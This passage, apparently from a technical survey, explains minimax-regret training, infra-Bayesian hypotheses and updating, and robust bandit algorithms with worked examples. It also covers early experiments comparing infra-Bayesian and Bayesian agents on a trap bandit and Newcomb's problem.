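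The worst-case rule doesn't offer the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it too can permit the wrong goal if some levels have low scores for every policy. For instance, if the mouse can't reach the cheese in one maze, every policy scores 0 there, so a policy can ignore the cheese in other mazes without lowering its minimum score.

Their guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because the guarantee must then allow for regret that no policy can avoid. If the simulator also contained T-mazes like Beukman and colleagues', where a regret of 1 is unavoidable, a mouse could ignore the cheese in every ordinary maze and still satisfy the regret rule. The method also relies on correct rewards in the rare levels, and a designer who never thought about cheese outside the corner may not have specified the reward for finding it there.

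Even a correct measure of regret doesn't distinguish a missed opportunity from harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise this objection to all measures that compare an agent with the best possible one. Suppose the best policy is worth 110 and the agent's is worth 90. The agent's regret is 20 whether the world without it would have been worth 0 or 100, but in the second case deploying it does damage. They propose measuring damage on a scale that runs from the value of the world without the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They don't test this measure as a training objective, but it suggests that a bound on regret should come with a separate check that the agent is better than no agent.

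## Infra-Bayesian agents: learning with hypotheses that are sets

Minimax-regret training protects an agent only in the levels its simulator can produce, and AIXI's predictions converge only if the true environment is in its mixture. Both guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't rely on this assumption. Each hypothesis in their theory is a set of environments, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. The agent scores a policy under each hypothesis by the policy's lowest value across the environments in the set, then averages these scores using a prior over the hypotheses.

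### Why realizability fails

A learner can't use a hypothesis that takes more computing power than the learner has, and an exact description of the physical world would take far more. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of distributions that included such a description would be intractably large. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to predict the rest of the world. The agent can still describe itself as part of that world, since a program can contain its own description, as the Gödel machine does.

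This problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the "grain of truth" problem, in which Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in H may not belong to H, so if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her may be false. For instance, if H contains every strategy that needs at most a second of computing per move, learning to play well against all of them will probably take more than a second per move.

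Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in a fixed class. These work well for some prediction problems, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning they usually require an infeasible amount of data, and that even in simple repeated choices regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class.

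### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose an agent watches a long string of bits. Before each bit, it can either pass or bet that the bit will be a 1, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Every even-numbered bit is a 1, but the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. An ordinary hypothesis must assign a probability to every bit, so every ordinary hypothesis the agent can use is wrong about the odd-numbered bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, H₁, can specify that the even-numbered bits are 1 and include every possible way of producing the odd-numbered bits. Under H₁, the best policy is to bet on the even-numbered bits and pass on the others, which wins 1 for every two bits whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

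It may seem that such an agent just assumes the worst, and so will miss any pattern in the odd bits. Kosoy's reply is that it assumes the worst only about what no hypothesis constrains. Let H₂ be a narrower hypothesis, under which the even bits are 1 and each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.8, whatever came before. Suppose the agent gives H₂ a weight of only 5% and H₁ the other 95%, and that 1,000 odd bits are still to come. It could bet on the odd bits until it has lost a total of 10 on them, and then stop. Under H₁, this policy loses 10 at worst. Under H₂, it wins about 600 even in the worst case, because it almost never reaches the limit. Compared with passing on the odd bits, the policy is worth

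0.05 × 600 − 0.95 × 10 = 20.5,

so the agent tries the bets. If it had applied the worst-case rule to all the environments in H₁ and H₂ at once, it would never have bet on an odd bit.

Using a prior also helps with hopeless environments, such as the one in AIXI's candidate set that always gives a reward of 0. If such an environment is a separate hypothesis with its own weight, it adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

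This works only if the hopeless case is a separate hypothesis. Suppose the agent's hypotheses all include an environment in which the bookmaker collects losing bets but never pays out on winning ones. Then no bet has a worst-case value above 0, and the agent might as well pass on every bit. So someone has to decide which doubts to express as weights in the prior and which to put inside the sets, and this decision can matter as much as the choice of prior. (Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI avoids this decision, because the missing probability in each hypothesis determines its set.)

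### Updating with an offset

In the two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn, a bettor who updates each prior separately plans to name black but then names red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by keeping two quantities that separate updating discards: how probable each distribution made the observation, and how much utility the agent would have had if it had observed something else.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Its basic object is an affine measure, or *a-measure*, written (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. If f gives the utility of each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

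λE_μ[f] + b.

A belief is a set of a-measures, and Kosoy and Appel call this set an infradistribution. The lower expectation of f is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives f, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Before any observation, an ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

Suppose the agent now makes an observation. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

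(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)f]).

The first part deletes the histories that the observation ruled out, without scaling the remaining probabilities back up to 1. The second part adds to the offset the expected utility that the deleted histories contributed. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant utility of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant utility of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Shifting and rescaling don't change the ranking of policies. If the set has only one member, the result is Bayes' rule.

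An example shows why the agent needs the offset as well as the scale. Suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. The agent would have earned 0.6 after any other observation, so the offsets are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B. It can now choose action x, which earns 1 under A and 0 under B, or action y, which earns 0 under A and 1 under B.

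| Action | Value under A | Value under B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.594 + 0 = 0.594 | 0.594 |
| y | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.594 + 0.01 = 0.604 | 0.3 |

The agent chooses x, which suits A, the distribution that gave the observation 50 times the probability. If the agent had updated A and B separately, both actions would have had a lowest value of 0, and the evidence would have made no difference. The scale factors wouldn't have helped without the offsets, because x would still be worth 0 under B and y 0 under A.

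The same calculation works for the urn. Since b now stands for the offset, let q be the probability of black, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − q. The bettor wins on yellow, so the announcement "not yellow" moves 2/3 − q into the offset. Counting a win as 1, naming black is then worth

q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3

under every distribution, while naming red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q.

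| Probability of black (q) | Offset from yellow | Naming black | Naming red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The bettor still compares 2/3 with 1/3, exactly as before the announcement, and names black, because the offset keeps counting the yellow balls.

### An update that depends on the utility function

If yellow instead pays nothing, the same announcement rules out the same balls, but every offset is 0. Naming black has a lowest value of 0 and naming red has a lowest value of 1/3, so the bettor names red, as planned at the start. The bettor is consistent in both games, but responds differently to the same news because the games pay different amounts for yellow, which the bettor now knows wasn't drawn.

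A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs in the same way whatever it wants, so a weather forecaster can give the same updated probabilities to a farmer and an ice-cream seller. An infra-Bayesian forecaster could give both clients the same reduced distributions λμL, but each client would also need the original set to calculate an offset from their own utilities. An agent that received a new utility function partway through its life would also have to recalculate its offsets. The offset generally also depends on what the agent would have done after other observations, although in the urn example the agent has nothing left to decide after "yellow".

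This is a serious drawback if the updated set is supposed to describe what the agent believes about the ball. But Hanany and Klibanoff's example with the $60 option shows that any agent that follows the common preferences in both games has to accept it in some form. The infra-Bayesian update at least separates the effects of evidence and utilities, since the evidence determines λμL and the utilities enter only through the offset and the final rescaling.

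It also suits learning algorithms, which theorists judge over a whole run. If the aim is a high guaranteed total from the start, the agent should carry out the plan with the highest guarantee, and the update ensures that the agent still prefers that plan later. The case is weaker for an agent that discovers a mistake in its original set, or comes to think in terms that the set didn't contain, because it then has no particular reason to keep following its earlier plan.

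### Robust bandits

The update keeps the agent consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn which hypotheses are true. Kosoy and her coauthors study this kind of learning in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

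A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x. The learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one, h*, is true. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The arm and the outcome determine the reward. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

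The highest expected reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in one round is

V* = max over arms x of (min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward).

The learner's regret is

R_T = T × V* − E[r₁ + … + r_T].

So the learner is compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. This agent is easier to match than the best policy for the true environment, which is the standard in minimax-regret training. Suppose the learner knows that arm 1 wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Then V* is 0.4, from arm 2. If arm 1 wins 70% of the time and arm 2 wins 40%, a learner that always picks arm 2 averages 0.3 less per round than it would with arm 1, but it has no regret in Kosoy's sense.

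Kosoy's weaker standard allows learning in cases where a stronger one would rule it out. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. They also explain that the weaker standard doesn't make the learner too cautious, because more than one hypothesis can be true at once and the learner has to keep its regret low for every true one. If the list also contains the true hypothesis that arm 1 wins at least 65% of the time, the learner's average reward has to approach 0.65. The learner may still miss regularities that no hypothesis on the list describes.

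Kosoy proved that for a large class of robust bandits with a linear structure, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Its average shortfall per round is then proportional to 1/√T, so making the shortfall 10 times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds. No learner can improve on √T for this class, because it includes ordinary linear bandits, which were already known to have that limit.

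### From bandits to longer decisions

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a wider range of repeated decisions by letting each "action" be a policy for a whole episode and each "outcome" be everything that happens in that episode. One example is a household robot that can predict its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did before. Another is an AI system that manages an investment portfolio while other traders learn from its behaviour and try to profit from it. In both cases, a set of distributions reflects what the agent knows about the other people more accurately than a single distribution could.

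Their learner makes its forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's odds lie outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis tends to profit when the odds are far from its set, but can't end up with more than all the money. This limits how wrong the forecasts can be. If there are N hypotheses and δ is the tolerated chance of failure, the forecasts' total error over the run is at most

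ln(2N/δ),

where the error in each round is a squared distance between 0 and 1. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this is about 10.6, however long the run.

The market has one more bettor, who profits when the odds are too optimistic about rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm always pays 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is compatible with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis has no reason to correct it. But a learner that relied on this forecast would overestimate the arm's reward.

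To choose an action, the learner considers the hypotheses that roughly fit its current forecasts and picks a lottery over actions with low regret against all of them. If it does badly, the outcomes will usually show that some of these hypotheses don't fit. Appel and Kosoy measure how much regret is still possible when the forecasts are within ε of fitting a hypothesis. If this amount shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good forecasts are possible, regret grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T raised to any fixed power less than 1.

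Their method improves Kosoy's bound for linear bandits, which grew with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class and now grows in proportion to it. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they obtain regret of about

H × √(S³AT).

The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so the new one is lower in long enough runs. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a difference in how the two bounds scale rewards, this happens once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes with ten states (S) and five actions (A). The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

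### Learning with an ellipsoid

In an October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak describe a polynomial-time learner for a linear case. The arms are the points of a ball in any number of dimensions, the outcomes are the points of another ball, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. The adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the equations.

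For example, let the arm be a number x between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be a pair (y₁, y₂) whose squares add up to at most 1. The reward is y₁ + y₂. Under the true hypothesis, y₁ averages 0.6x, and y₂ is restricted only by the limit on the squares. If the learner plays x = 1, y₁ averages 0.6 and y₂ can average as low as −0.8, so the guaranteed average reward is −0.2. No other arm guarantees more. The learner has to approach this value without knowing in advance how the average of y₁ depends on x.

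It combines each arm and average outcome into one vector, here (1, x, y₁, y₂). Under the true hypothesis, all the possible vectors lie in a flat slice of the whole space, given by y₁ = 0.6x. The learner approximates this slice with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that starts out tiny and grows as outcomes come in. It treats an average outcome as possible if the corresponding vector lies inside the ellipsoid. The simpler version of the algorithm repeats three steps:

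1. If some arm has no possible outcome yet, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

The learner chooses its arm optimistically, because the ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't used yet. This is safe because, like Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, the learner either gets roughly the reward it hoped for or discovers something new. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the reward is at least the worst case the learner calculated, which is at most about 1/√n below V*. If the average lies outside, the learner may lose a lot in those n rounds, but it then stretches the ellipsoid. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor and its size has a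 limit, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of n.

The total regret is therefore about

n log n + T/√n,

and setting n to about T^(2/3) makes this roughly T^(2/3). The better version doesn't wait for n rounds. It updates the ellipsoid as soon as the running average is clearly outside, and replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a penalty that grows with distance. This reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which found it from their notes.

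The learner may never find the true hypothesis. If the adversary in the example always keeps y₂ at 0, the learner never sees that y₂ could be −0.8. It loses nothing by not knowing this, because playing x = 1 then earns 0.6 per round, well above the guaranteed −0.2.

The agent chooses the arm that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert the minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with nine quadratic constraints, regardless of the number of dimensions. A known algorithm solves such problems efficiently to any desired accuracy.

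Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of points whose coordinates are at least 0 and add up to 1. This case matters because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Another is to replace the ball of arms with a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. A third is to allow equations that multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together. In all these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy if the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

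### The trap bandit

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It stores a belief as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of the full set. Updating never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. When they gave the agent a single a-measure in four ordinary bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

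Their main experiment has two arms. One wins 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but no weights on safe and risky, so it considers the worse of the two. The Bayesian agents also have a prior over safe and risky. The agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always choose the arm that currently looks best. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world, not Kosoy's weaker measure.

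| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the safe arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore means that the agent pulled the trapped arm once, and 609.6 means more than 60 pulls. In the mostly safe worlds, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull than the better one, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically picked the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100.

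The experiment clearly shows how much reward an agent can lose through a wrong prior, and that an agent without this prior avoids the loss. But a Bayesian needn't know the true share of risky worlds to be safe. If it has learned which arm wins more often and assigns probability α to the world being risky, that arm has an expected value of about 0.7 − 10α and the other has 0.3, so it should avoid the first arm whenever α is above 0.04. A Bayesian that started with α at 0.1 or 0.5 would also have been cautious. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to choose α, but the agent acts cautiously even when there is good evidence that nearly all worlds are safe.

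Another of their tests uses the two arms with known ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2 and falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, whereas a Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pick arm 2.

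They also tried Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor has put $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take an open box containing $1 as well. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so an agent that compares whole policies should take one box when α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent does so. However, Aryal and colleagues told it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, which left nothing to learn and no ambiguity. Any agent that compared policies with the same formula would have made the same choice. (Kosoy and Appel's original theory represents a perfect predictor by a set with one environment for each possible prediction. A wrong prediction counts as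 infinitely good for the agent, so in the worst case the prediction is always right.)

### Criticisms

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, since at least one hypothesis still has to be true. A more detailed hypothesis guarantees more but is more likely to be false, and one that allows everything is always true but guarantees nothing useful. Kosoy hopes that the world has some simple properties that a learner can discover and use, even though the world as a whole is too complex for it. That is much more plausible than assuming that the world is simple, but whether a given learner's hypotheses include the useful properties is an empirical question that can't be answered by the theorems.

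The prior over hypotheses also brings back the problem of dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter found in AIXI, because an agent that gives one hypothesis too much weight can fail to ever test it. Regret bounds that hold for every hypothesis on a list don't depend on a prior, but they require a list whose hypotheses the agent can learn without falling into permanent traps.

Some hypotheses leave an agent nothing to learn, such as the hypothesis that a coin's bias can change without limit at every toss. Theorists have results for particular classes, such as linear bandits, but no general account of which hypotheses a useful agent should have.

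Cautious people don't usually behave as though the worst will happen, so the agent's use of the worst case within each hypothesis needs a justification. The best justification is that the worst case gives a lower limit on what the agent will earn whenever the hypothesis is true, while the best case or a mixture of the two does not. This is a good reason if the designer wants a guarantee, but it is less persuasive if the set's limits are rough guesses.

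The experiments are still very small. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. They report that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike that of the theoretical learners. Larger problems would need approximations that nobody has yet tested. Kosoy and Pathak hope their techniques might lead to an efficient version of Appel and Kosoy's learner, which would cover robust reinforcement learning with a finite number of states.
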